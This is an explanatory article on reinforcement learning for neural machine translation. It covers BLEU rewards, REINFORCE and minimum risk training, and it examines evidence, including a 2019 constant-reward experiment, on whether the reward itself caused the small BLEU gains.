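# Did the reward cause the gains from reinforcement learning in neural machine translation?

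## How a translation model is trained on a reward

In neural machine translation, a single neural network takes a sentence in one language and outputs a translation in another. The method grew out of work published around 2014 and within a few years had largely replaced older statistical systems, which relied on counts of words and phrases. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) lists Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon among the companies running it in production. Engineers train the network on a large collection of sentences paired with human translations. From 2015 on, several research groups added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own translations, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Scores on test sets usually rose a little, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about why.

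### From scores to sentences

The network builds a translation from left to right out of tokens, which are words or, for rarer words, fragments of words. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum runs over a great many tokens. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, the paper that started the disagreement, worked with a German–English system that had 30,715 of them. Once the system has fixed a token, that token joins the input for the next position, and the process repeats until an end-of-sentence token comes up. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

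$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Pretraining, the supervised first stage, adjusts these same probabilities. The training program feeds in the source sentence and the reference translation up to some position, then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the reference's next token, called the gold token. It minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the sum of $-\log P$ over all the gold tokens. A gold token with probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69. Stahlberg shows that this amounts to pulling the network towards a distribution that puts probability 1 on the reference and 0 on every other sentence, including good paraphrases of the reference.

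A pretrained model gives probabilities, which must then be used to choose a sentence. Checking every candidate is infeasible. Stahlberg calculates that a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more possible translations of twenty words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each position. It is fast, but it can't change earlier choices, so it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a sequence with probability 0.24, though the sequence through B has probability 0.36.

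Beam search reduces the damage by carrying several partial translations forward and keeping the best few at each step. With a beam of two, it would find the sequence that goes through B. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) puts the usual benefit at one or two points of BLEU, the standard quality score, with a running time that grows with the width of the beam. But Stahlberg notes that a more exhaustive search, such as one with a wider beam, often finds worse translations, because the most probable sentence under the model is frequently not the best one.

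A model can also generate a translation by sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so that a token with probability 0.1 is drawn one time in ten. Systems that translate for users normally use greedy decoding or beam search. Reinforcement learning mostly uses sampling, because it has to try outputs other than the most probable one. Training therefore uses random draws from the whole distribution, while the evaluation afterwards uses only outputs that are among the most probable.

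### BLEU

BLEU dates from 2002, when Papineni and colleagues proposed it as a cheap substitute for slow human evaluation. It compares a translation with a reference by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. *TensorBLEU* (2025), a paper on computing the score quickly during training, restates the formula:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

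Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. With the usual weights of one quarter each, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four shares. The brevity penalty BP equals 1 for a translation at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ for a shorter one, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ is the translation length.

Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Friday morning" and the translation is "the committee will meet on Friday morning". All seven single words in the translation match, as do five of the six word pairs (all but "meet on"), three of the five triples, and one of the four runs of four. The geometric mean of 1, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4 is 0.595. The translation has seven words and the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty is 0.867. Multiplying the mean by the penalty gives 0.515, so omitting one word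 lowers the score from 100 to 51.5 on the customary scale of 0 to 100.

BLEU clips the counts to guard against padding, so the output "the the the the" gets credit for only one "the" if the reference has only one. But a good paraphrase can score zero. "The panel convenes again Friday morning" means much the same as the reference, yet the two have no three-word sequence in common, so one of the shares is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Researchers reduce this problem by pooling the counts over an entire test set when they report results, and by smoothing the counts when they score single sentences.

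The score also depends on how people compute it. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used configurations, mostly because they split and normalize the reference text differently. This rules out comparing small gains across papers. A before-and-after comparison within one paper avoids the problem if it uses a single configuration, but it is still affected by variation between models. Stahlberg cites an observation by Sennrich and colleagues that models with the same architecture, data and number of training iterations can differ by up to 1 BLEU.

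Ordinary training cannot optimize BLEU directly because it needs a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the objective improves fastest, and BLEU has no usable one. A small change to a parameter slightly shifts every token probability, but the greedy translation stays the same, and so does its score. With a larger change, a different token eventually becomes the most probable at some position, so the translation changes and BLEU jumps. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

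### The translation model as a policy

Reinforcement learning gets around this by optimizing an average. In its vocabulary the translation model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. An action is the choice of the next token. The situation is the source sentence plus the tokens so far. When the sentence is complete, the policy receives a reward $r(y)$, for instance the BLEU score of the sentence divided by 100. The objective is the expected reward, which averages over everything the policy might have produced:

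$$R(\theta) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

with $\theta$ standing for the network's parameters. Suppose there were only two possible translations, with rewards 0.5 and 0.3 and probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The expected reward is 0.42. Shift one percentage point of probability to the better translation and it becomes 0.422. Neither reward has moved, but the average responds smoothly to the probabilities, and the probabilities respond smoothly to the parameters. Nobody has to differentiate BLEU.

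A second motive people gave for the method was exposure bias. In pretraining the model only continues reference text, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes.

The sum over all possible translations is of course far too long to compute. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, had already supplied the tool for estimating its gradient from samples, a family of update rules he called REINFORCE. The derivation takes one line. Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$,

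$$\nabla R(\theta) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla P_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

An expectation over the policy's own outputs is something one can estimate by drawing from the policy. So the program samples a translation $y$, scores it, and changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \big(r(y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

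where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a reward baseline, which can be zero for the moment.

This update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient (up to the factor $\alpha$), meaning that the average update over many samples from the same policy would approach the true gradient. Probable translations are sampled more often than improbable ones, but the logarithm corrects for this. The gradient of $\log P$ is the gradient of $P$ divided by $P$, so when a translation with a probability of one in a hundred is sampled, the gradient of its probability is multiplied by a hundred. An update from a single sample can still point in almost any direction, and translation systems are trained with few samples. Choshen and colleagues give 1 to 20 as the usual range.

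The log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its tokens, so every token in the sampled sentence receives the same reward, whether it was a good choice or a mistake. Ranzato and colleagues show that, at the softmax, the score of the sampled token moves by an amount proportional to $(r-b)(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current probability. The score of every other token $j$ in the vocabulary moves in the opposite direction, in proportion to $(r-b)\,p_j$. Apart from the factor $r-b$, this is the supervised update with the sampled token in place of the gold token.

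The reward baseline $b$ can determine whether training makes a translation more or less probable, even when its BLEU score stays the same. If a sampled token had probability 0.25 and its sentence earned a reward of 0.5, then with $b = 0$ the token's score goes up by 0.375 times the learning rate. With $b = 0.6$, the average reward of recent sentences, it goes down by 0.075 times the learning rate. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline training never directly lowers the probability of a sampled sentence, and only raises it less when the sentence is bad. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, describe the baseline's effect as changing the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between roughly −0.5 and 0.5.

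Subtracting $b$ does not change the goal of training, because on average it adds nothing to the gradient. The probabilities of all translations sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and the extra term contributes $b$ times zero. This holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the output just sampled, a condition Williams states. Subtracting $b$ does change how much individual updates vary, and a good choice of $b$ reduces that variation. A common choice is a running average of past rewards. Williams's theorem does not determine which choice is best, and he could only report a general belief that comparing rewards with their recent average works better.

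Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialized network, because such a network almost never samples anything worth rewarding. They illustrate the gap with perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, which was about 50 for a good language model on one of their data sets and about 10,000 for a random one. Reinforcement learning in translation therefore almost always begins from a pretrained model. This includes minimum risk training, a variant that compares several sampled translations of the same sentence. The pretrained model is already good, and it also determines which outputs are tried during reinforcement learning.

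### Peaked and flat distributions

The mode of a distribution over tokens is the most probable token in a given context. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out the probability is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and for a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens it reaches about 10.3 (in natural logarithms) when all are equally likely. A distribution is peaked when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Choshen and colleagues measure peakiness by the probability of the mode, the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, and the entropy, which falls as the other two rise.

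The simplest way to change peakiness on purpose is temperature, a number $\tau$ that divides all the scores before the softmax, giving $p_i \propto e^{z_i/\tau}$. Below 1 it sharpens the distribution and above 1 it flattens it. Here is an invented distribution over five continuations of "the committee will", before and after sharpening with $\tau = 0.5$, which comes to squaring each probability and rescaling:

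| | Before ($\tau = 1$) | After ($\tau = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| meet | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| convene | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| gather | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| reconvene | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| sit | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Two most likely tokens together | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Entropy | 1.46 | 1.10 |

The sharpening used no information about which word is right. If the reference has "reconvene", the model is now worse by the standard of pretraining. Sampled translations will contain "meet" more often, which helps if "meet" is right. Greedy decoding gives the same output as before, since dividing all the scores by the same number cannot change their order. Beam search can produce better or worse translations, because it compares products of probabilities along different prefixes, and sharpening changes the distribution after each prefix by a different amount.

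Reinforcement learning changes a model's distributions less uniformly than a change in temperature does. Its updates differ from token to token, and because all contexts share the same parameters, an update for one sentence also affects others. As it sharpens the distributions, it can also move a close runner-up ahead of the most likely token in a few cases, which changes the greedy output.

If a BLEU reward works as intended, training moves probability towards translations with higher BLEU. But training also applies many further updates to the pretrained model, nearly all of them to outputs that were already probable, and it may make the model's output distribution more peaked. Choshen and colleagues got about the same gain from a reward that was identical for every output, so they had reason to ask whether a higher score after such training comes from the information in the reward or from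 something else the procedure does to the model.

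## Small gains from training on BLEU, 2015 to 2018

In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues reported a gain of about three BLEU points from a BLEU reward on German–English translation. With greedy decoding, the pretrained model scored 17.74 and the tuned one 20.73. The model was a small LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory forward from word to word, trained on 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talk subtitles. Their method, MIXER, started with 25 passes over the data in ordinary pretraining. For the next five passes, they kept the supervised loss on all but the last three words of each sentence and used REINFORCE on those three. They then extended REINFORCE to the last six words, and so on backwards until it covered the whole sentence.

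They also tried a method without a reward, Data as Demonstrator. During training, it sometimes feeds the model its own previous word instead of the reference's, but the target is still the reference's next word. This addresses only exposure bias, and it reached 20.12 BLEU, so about four fifths of MIXER's improvement could be achieved without scoring any translations. On headline summarization, though, Data as Demonstrator did slightly worse than plain pretraining (12.18 against 13.01 on ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that also occur in the output), while MIXER reached 16.22.

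Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) reported much larger gains in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. Their method raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets, but by only 1.4 on English–French and 1.6 on English–German. They suggested that the gains differed because Chinese is more distant from English than French and German are, and because the Chinese–English data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one. Four references give more n-grams to match, so a point is probably easier to gain. Two human evaluators compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had made which. They preferred the tuned model's version in about 54% of cases and the pretrained model's in about 23%. The sample is small, but the two evaluators agreed closely.

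### Google's human evaluation

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a much larger attempt. Engineers at Google pretrained an LSTM with eight encoder and eight decoder layers on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then ran reinforcement learning for about three more days. Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, they used a related score, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU is the smaller of two fractions: the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. Averaged over eight models, English–French rose from 38.95 to 39.92 BLEU. English–German fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had gained about 0.4 on the development set, the separate data the engineers used to choose settings.

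Adjusting the beam search, a much simpler method, achieved part of the French gain without reinforcement learning. Beam search tends to favour short translations, because every extra word lowers the total probability. The engineers corrected for this with two adjustments, one for length and one for source words left untranslated. On the English–French development set, these raised the pretrained model's BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4, but the tuned model's only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points with a plain beam search and 0.8 with an adjusted one. The engineers' explanation is that the tuned model had already learned not to translate too little or too much.

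The engineers then had raters fluent in both languages score English–French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), seeing four versions side by side. For this test they combined eight models into an ensemble, which reduced the BLEU gain slightly, to 0.81.

| System | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
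| Neural ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The engineers offered three possible explanations: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for raters to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality. The raters could detect large differences, since they scored the neural systems more than half a point above the phrase-based one. That gap is about 0.18 rating points per point of BLEU, and at that rate reinforcement learning would raise ratings by roughly 0.14. This estimate is crude, because differences in BLEU between different kinds of system don't reliably match differences in human ratings, and 500 sentences may be too few to detect a rise of 0.14. Even so, the result led Google to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

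### Smaller gains on stronger models

Two later studies used newer architectures. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, worked mainly with convolutional networks, which process windows of neighbouring words. They compared five ways of training on whole candidate translations scored by BLEU. All five improved a German–English model, raising its score from 32.23 to between 32.55 and 32.84, with minimum risk training scoring highest. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used the Transformer, which soon became the standard architecture, and returned to REINFORCE.

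The table shows the main results. The rows differ in data, decoding and how the researchers computed BLEU, so only the change within a row means much.

| Study | Model | Language pair | Pretrained | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | Small LSTM, greedy decoding | German–English | 17.74 | 20.73 | +2.99 |
| Shen and colleagues | Recurrent network with attention | Chinese–English, 2003 test set | 33.73 | 40.93 | +7.20 |
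| | same | English–French | 29.88 | 31.30 | +1.42 |
| | same | English–German | 16.45 | 18.02 | +1.57 |
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | Deep LSTM | English–French | 38.95 | 39.92 | +0.97 |
| | same | English–German | 24.67 | 24.60 | −0.07 |
| Edunov and colleagues | Small LSTM | German–English | 23.93 | 26.68 | +2.75 |
| | Convolutional | German–English | 32.23 | 32.84 | +0.61 |
| | Convolutional | English–French | 40.58 | 40.95 | +0.37 |
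| | Convolutional with self-attention | English–French | 41.02 | 41.22 | +0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Transformer | English–German | 27.02 | 27.48 | +0.46 |
| | Transformer | English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.63 | +0.51 |
| | Transformer | Chinese–English | 24.29 | 25.04 | +0.75 |
| | Transformer with added monolingual text | Chinese–English | 26.13 | 26.73 | +0.60 |

Edunov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that gains shrink as the pretrained model improves. On the same German–English task, minimum risk training improved a small LSTM by 2.75 BLEU points and a stronger convolutional network by 0.61. On English–French, adding self-attention (direct links between positions in the output) improved the pretrained model by 0.44 points, and minimum risk training then added 0.20 instead of 0.37. Stahlberg's survey similarly concluded that reinforcement learning had produced gains in isolated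 experiments, but that improving stronger systems with it was hard.

The gain from reinforcement learning didn't always shrink as the pretrained model got stronger. Wu and colleagues strengthened their Chinese–English model with monolingual text paired with machine translations. The gain fell to 0.29 with extra Chinese text alone and to 0.34 with extra English text alone. With both, the pretrained model was stronger still, but the gain was 0.60.

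Edunov and colleagues pretrained one model with ordinary cross-entropy and another with label smoothing, which reserves a little of the target probability for the other tokens in the vocabulary and so discourages overconfident predictions. The smoothed model started with a higher BLEU score (32.21 against 31.74) and also gained more from minimum risk training (0.64 against 0.33). They attributed the larger gain to the smoothed model's less sharp distributions, which they thought made a better starting point. Their results fit two explanations of why this might help. A flatter model may let training use the reward to select from a wider range of outputs, or training may help partly by sharpening the distribution, in which case a flatter model has more sharpening left to do.

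### Keeping the training stable

All of these groups began from a pretrained model. Shen and colleagues noted that a random start was possible but took much longer to converge. Ranzato and colleagues found that a randomly initialized model could not learn even when they mixed the supervised loss with REINFORCE, and that they had to shift gradually from one to the other.

Training could still go wrong after a good start. Minimum risk training has a setting that controls how sharply it weights the probable translations in its sample, and Shen and colleagues found the results very sensitive to it. BLEU on the development set dropped dramatically at 0.1, improved consistently at 0.005, and was lower at 0.0001 than at 0.005. They also put the reference translation into every sample. When Edunov and colleagues tried that, training could become unstable. The model learned to give low probability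 to nearly everything, and only slightly more to the reference, which ruined the candidates it generated, so they left the reference out.

Researchers also kept the learning rate low. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.0001 for reinforcement learning, after an initial 0.1 in pretraining.

The remedy that raised scores most was keeping the supervised loss in the training objective. Google's engineers gave it a weight of only 0.017 relative to the expected reward, while both later groups gave it 30% of the total. In a smaller German–English run by Edunov and colleagues, minimum risk training alone raised BLEU from 32.21 to 32.45, and combining it with the supervised loss raised BLEU to 32.85. Choosing between the two losses at random for each example gave 32.61. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE alone added 0.21 points on English–German, 0.35 on English–Chinese and 0.43 on Chinese–English.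 Adding the supervised loss increased those gains to 0.46, 0.51 and 0.75. Across these experiments, roughly a third to two thirds of the improvement appeared only when the model kept training on reference translations.

Wu and colleagues also tested several refinements that earlier papers had recommended, running each configuration at least five times:

- **Reward shaping** gives credit during the sentence instead of only at the end. After each token the program computes the BLEU of the partial translation, and the token's reward is the total change in BLEU from that point to the end. This added at most 0.05 points.
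- **A reward baseline**, which they estimated with a small extra network, changed the scores by between −0.04 and +0.02.
- **Sampling** translations at random for the reward, instead of taking them from beam search, was better by about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Wu and colleagues took the null result for the reward baseline as a sign that the updates were less noisy than they had expected. They guessed that the pretrained model's probability was already so concentrated that a single sampled translation represented the rest well enough. Their finding that sampling worked better than beam search contradicts Edunov and colleagues, who got better results from beam search at every sample size they tried. The difference between the algorithms may explain this. Minimum risk training compares up to 16 candidates for one sentence, so it may benefit from close competitors like those beam search must later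 choose between. Wu and colleagues' version of REINFORCE updates on a single translation at a time and may need the variety that sampling provides.

### What the comparisons could not separate

The headline results all compare a tuned model with an untuned one, and the two differ in more than the reward. The tuned model has had more updates, has trained on its own outputs and, in both later studies, has usually had more supervised training. Google's engineers also switched off dropout for the reinforcement learning phase. Dropout disables random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, and turning it off for 400,000 steps could by itself change a model.

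Edunov and colleagues found that ordinary supervised training could still improve their strongest English–French model, which started at 41.02 BLEU. An epoch of minimum risk training, which uses a BLEU-based loss, raised the score to 41.22 on the full data. Supervised training on only the news commentary in that data, which is closer to the test set, raised it to 41.26. Minimum risk training on the news commentary reached 41.47, about 0.2 higher than supervised training on the same text. This comparison is fairer than most of the others, but it still changes the training procedure along with the reward.

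Two groups kept the training procedure fixed and changed the reward. Shen and colleagues ran minimum risk training on Chinese–English with three scores. Rewarding BLEU raised development-set BLEU from 30.48 to 36.71. Rewarding a low TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, improved TER from 60.85 to 53.83, but BLEU fell slightly, to 30.14. In Ranzato and colleagues' summarization experiments, a model trained on BLEU scored 9.32 on BLEU and one trained on ROUGE scored 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the pretrained model.

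This is the best evidence from the period that the reward mattered, because swapping one score for another should have changed little if the procedure alone had produced the gains. But TER and ROUGE are not neutral substitutes for BLEU. ROUGE-2 as used here measures only recall, so it favours longer outputs, whose unmatched words lower BLEU. Training on a reward that favours different outputs from BLEU can lower BLEU even if much of the gain from training on BLEU does not come from the reward. Measuring how much of the gain remains without an informative reward requires removing the information, for instance by giving every output the same score, as Choshen and colleagues did in 2019. None of the five studies reported a run with constant or random rewards.

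Wu and colleagues wanted to use Chinese sentences that had no English translation. They had the pretrained model translate each sentence by beam search and treated its output as the reference. Then they sampled more translations from the model and rewarded them for their BLEU against that reference. The reward therefore measured agreement with the model's own preferred translation and included no outside judgement of quality. The Chinese–English score still rose from 24.29 to 25.22, slightly above the 25.04 from reinforcement learning on real references. The training also added four million new Chinese sentences and a supervised loss on the machine-made references, which may have contributed to the gain. The reward itself provided some useful guidance, because a beam-search translation is usually better than a random sample, so moving towards it is often an improvement.

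## The 2019 experiment: a constant reward did as well as BLEU

Choshen and colleagues ran the control that the earlier studies lacked. They trained a translation model with REINFORCE on a BLEU reward, then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output. The test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the BLEU reward and to 30.72 with the constant reward. They posted the paper in July 2019 and presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

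### The two training runs

Choshen and colleagues used a Transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. They pretrained it on German–English data from the 2015 edition of WMT, a yearly workshop that provides shared training and test sets. They stopped when BLEU on the development set had not risen for ten evaluations in a row, which took about seven days on four graphics processors.

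For the reinforcement learning they took over a recipe from Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017). Yang and colleagues had rewarded a mixture of BLEU and the verdict of a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell machine translations from human ones. Choshen and colleagues used the BLEU part. It scores each token separately, instead of giving the whole sentence one reward. Suppose the model has sampled "the committee will convene" so far. The program has the model finish the sentence twenty times at random, scores the twenty translations against the reference, and gives "convene" the average:

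$$r(y_t) = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{n=1}^{20} \mathrm{BLEU}(y_1, \dots, y_t, s_n)$$

where $s_n$ is the $n$-th sampled ending. If sentences tend to turn out well after "convene", the token earns a high reward, even if the model makes a mistake later in the translation it actually sampled.

This takes a lot of computation. A translation of 20 tokens needs 380 sampled endings, and this stage took about as long as pretraining. In tests with a recurrent network, Yang and colleagues had found that 5 or 10 endings per token gave no improvement or made training unstable, while more than 20 added little.

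Training used sentences from the same collection as pretraining, with 5,000 sentences per epoch and one sampled translation per sentence. It stopped after ten epochs without a better development score. Choshen and colleagues report that training usually lasted about 30 epochs, or 150,000 sentences. They tuned the learning rate and the reward baseline on the development set and copied the other settings from Yang and colleagues.

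For the second run they replaced the averaged BLEU score with 1. A bad translation then counts for as much as a good one.

### Scores and entropy

| Reward during training | Test BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 30.31 | – |
| Expected BLEU | 30.73 | +0.42 |
| 1 for every output | 30.72 | +0.41 |
| Several other reward functions | 30.73 to 30.84 | +0.42 to +0.53 |

The constant reward carried no information about translation quality, yet training with it gained 0.41 points, compared with 0.42 for the BLEU reward. A researcher who had seen only the first two rows would have credited the full 0.42 to BLEU.

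The gain is typical in size for this kind of training. With BLEU as the only reward, Yang and colleagues had improved a Transformer by 0.19 points on English–German and 0.34 on Chinese–English. With the discriminator as the only reward, the gains were 0.45 and 0.50, which suggested that a better reward makes a better model. In Choshen and colleagues' experiment, the choice of reward hardly mattered. The best of the other reward functions they tried, which they don't name, beat the constant reward by only 0.12 points.

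Training also concentrated the model's probability on fewer tokens. Choshen and colleagues compared 1,000 contexts from the pretrained model with another 1,000 from the model trained on BLEU. The average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and the most likely token tended to be more probable. If these entropies use natural logarithms, the drop is equivalent to going from 31 equally likely tokens to 17. The two samples contained different contexts, but with 1,000 in each, chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

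The paper doesn't report entropy for the translation model trained on the constant reward, so the experiment doesn't connect the gain of 0.41 to peakiness. The model's distributions probably did become more peaked, because a constant reward had that effect in the paper's simulations.

### The four reasons

Choshen and colleagues offer four reasons to think the reward did not cause their gains: the matching scores, the effect of a reward baseline, the rise in peakiness, and the slow convergence of their simulations. I would not give them equal weight.

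The matching scores are the most direct evidence that a gain of this size does not require the information in BLEU. The BLEU run may still have worked differently, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. But the two rewards also changed the ranking of gold tokens similarly, which makes it less likely that the scores matched by coincidence.

The baseline result has drawn less attention but, if it holds up, is nearly as damaging to the claim that the reward caused the gains. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant from the BLEU reward to make the expected reward zero, the model stopped learning. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and in their simulations centring the reward even sped up learning. But it removes the upward push that every sampled translation's probability gets regardless of quality. If the gain disappears with that push,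 the push probably caused it.

The centred run also helps test other explanations for the gains, such as longer training. It presumably used the same data, optimizer and stopping rule as the other runs, so if longer training alone had improved the model, the centred run should have improved too. But Choshen and colleagues describe this run in a single sentence and give no score for it. Training also ends after ten epochs without progress, so a run that learns slowly would look like one that doesn't learn. Other groups were able to train with a baseline. A learned baseline had barely changed Wu and colleagues' scores, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer later got higher scores with an average-reward baseline than without one.

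The argument from peakiness depends on the expectation that a more peaked model will score higher on BLEU. Choshen and colleagues based this expectation on a result from another field, in Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues' *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018). That paper compares ordinary language models with models trained against a discriminator. Both kinds write text from scratch, with no source sentence. In one test, a small network with random parameters stood in for the true source of the text, so Caccia and colleagues could compute exactly how probable each generated sentence was under that network. The score was the negative log-probability, where lower is better. Lowering the temperature improved this score more than adversarial training did. The best of four discriminator-trained models scored 6.91, while an ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 and 5.50 at a temperature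 of 0.4.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to translation. Caccia and colleagues were warning about scores that ignore variety. At a temperature of zero, their model of news text wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time. The version of BLEU common in their field compares each output with a whole collection of texts, so a model can get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence. A translation has to match the reference for its own source sentence, so repetition doesn't help. Caccia and colleagues also scored random samples, which improve at lower temperatures because the model draws fewer unlikely words, but lowering the temperature doesn't change the output of greedy decoding.

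So if peakiness did raise BLEU from 30.31 to 30.72, it must have worked through beam search or through changes uneven enough to replace some of the modes. One could easily check the first possibility by lowering the pretrained model's temperature, translating the test set again, and seeing whether the score rises, but Choshen and colleagues report no such test.

Choshen and colleagues' argument from the simulations is the weakest of their four. REINFORCE came close to the optimum only in the easiest conditions, when the right token was already near the top of the model's ranking. This is reason to doubt that reward training can repair large errors, but a gain of 0.42 BLEU doesn't require convergence, and a small shift in the right direction might be enough. As they point out, the simulations also trained a single softmax layer on one context at a time, so they leave out the parameters that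 contexts share in a real translation model.

### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment tested one algorithm on one language pair, and the gain was about 0.4 BLEU. Choshen and colleagues write that the improvement was very stable across metrics, trials and pretrained models, but they give no table of the variation between runs. Without it, readers can't tell whether the gains of 0.41 and 0.42 BLEU differ by more than chance.

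Other papers give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical text three times and found standard deviations of 0.36 to 0.53 BLEU on medical test sentences. For German–Romansh, the standard deviations were 0.08 to 0.19. These runs included pretraining. The spread is smaller when only the reinforcement learning varies. Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated each of their runs on familiar text three times from one pretrained model, and the standard deviations were between 0.01 and 0.11 with a beam of five.

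If the standard deviation in the 2019 experiment was 0.1, a gain of 0.42 points over a fixed pretrained model would be well outside the noise. But the difference between two tuned models would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a single pair of runs could have missed a true advantage of nearly 0.3 points for the BLEU reward. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the missed advantage could be about 0.15. The scores from the other reward functions were close together, which suggests that the standard deviation was nearer the lower figure. On these numbers, the constant reward probably accounts for most of the gain, but two scores are not enough to establish that it accounts for all of it.

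The choice of training text also matters, because the model had already trained on these sentences and their references until its development score stopped rising. A BLEU reward computed from the same references therefore gave it little new information. An informative reward may do no better than a constant one under these conditions, even if it would do much better on unfamiliar text. Kiegeland and Kreutzer raised this objection in 2021 and found that rewards did matter when the domain changed.

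Some of the gain common to both runs could also have come from supervised training. Yang and colleagues found plain policy-gradient updates unstable, so after each one they added an update on the reference translation, with a reward of 1. Choshen and colleagues say that they copied the remaining settings exactly, but they don't say whether they kept this step. If they did, both runs included the same supervised training. This matters because the supervised loss had added a lot to Wu and colleagues' gains. The failure of the centred run counts against this explanation, provided that that run included the same supervised updates.

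The constant-reward run also had some information about quality, because its stopping rule used BLEU on the development set. If Choshen and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the best development score, as is usual with early stopping, they were selecting among about thirty slightly different models. Such selection alone can add a few tenths of a point on the development set, although less of that gain should carry over to a separate test set.

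The result does not transfer directly to minimum risk training, the method behind the gains that Shen and colleagues and Edunov and colleagues reported. That method rescales the probabilities of the sampled translations into weights $Q(y_i)$ that add up to 1, and then maximizes

$$\sum_i Q(y_i)\, r(y_i)$$

If every reward is 1, this sum equals 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient is zero for every sample and the model doesn't change. With REINFORCE, a constant reward gives a zero update only on average, and individual updates still change the model. Rewarding every output equally could therefore explain the gains of 2019, but not those from minimum risk training.

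### How researchers read the result

Choshen and colleagues state their finding more strongly in some places than in others. Right after the constant-reward result, they write that an improvement in BLEU "may partially result from reward-independent factors". In the discussion they go further, saying they believe the improvements in their own experiments came from artefacts such as peakiness. They are more cautious about the field as a whole, where they think the gains probably come either from effects unrelated to the reward or from small adjustments among the tokens that the pretrained model already ranks highest. The reward could well guide such adjustments, but they suspect that reranking the model's outputs would achieve the same thing more easily.

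Three of the four researchers behind the 2019 experiment also co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022), which summarizes the earlier work as suggesting that the gains are "partly due to artifacts". The experiment supports this qualified claim better than the firm one.

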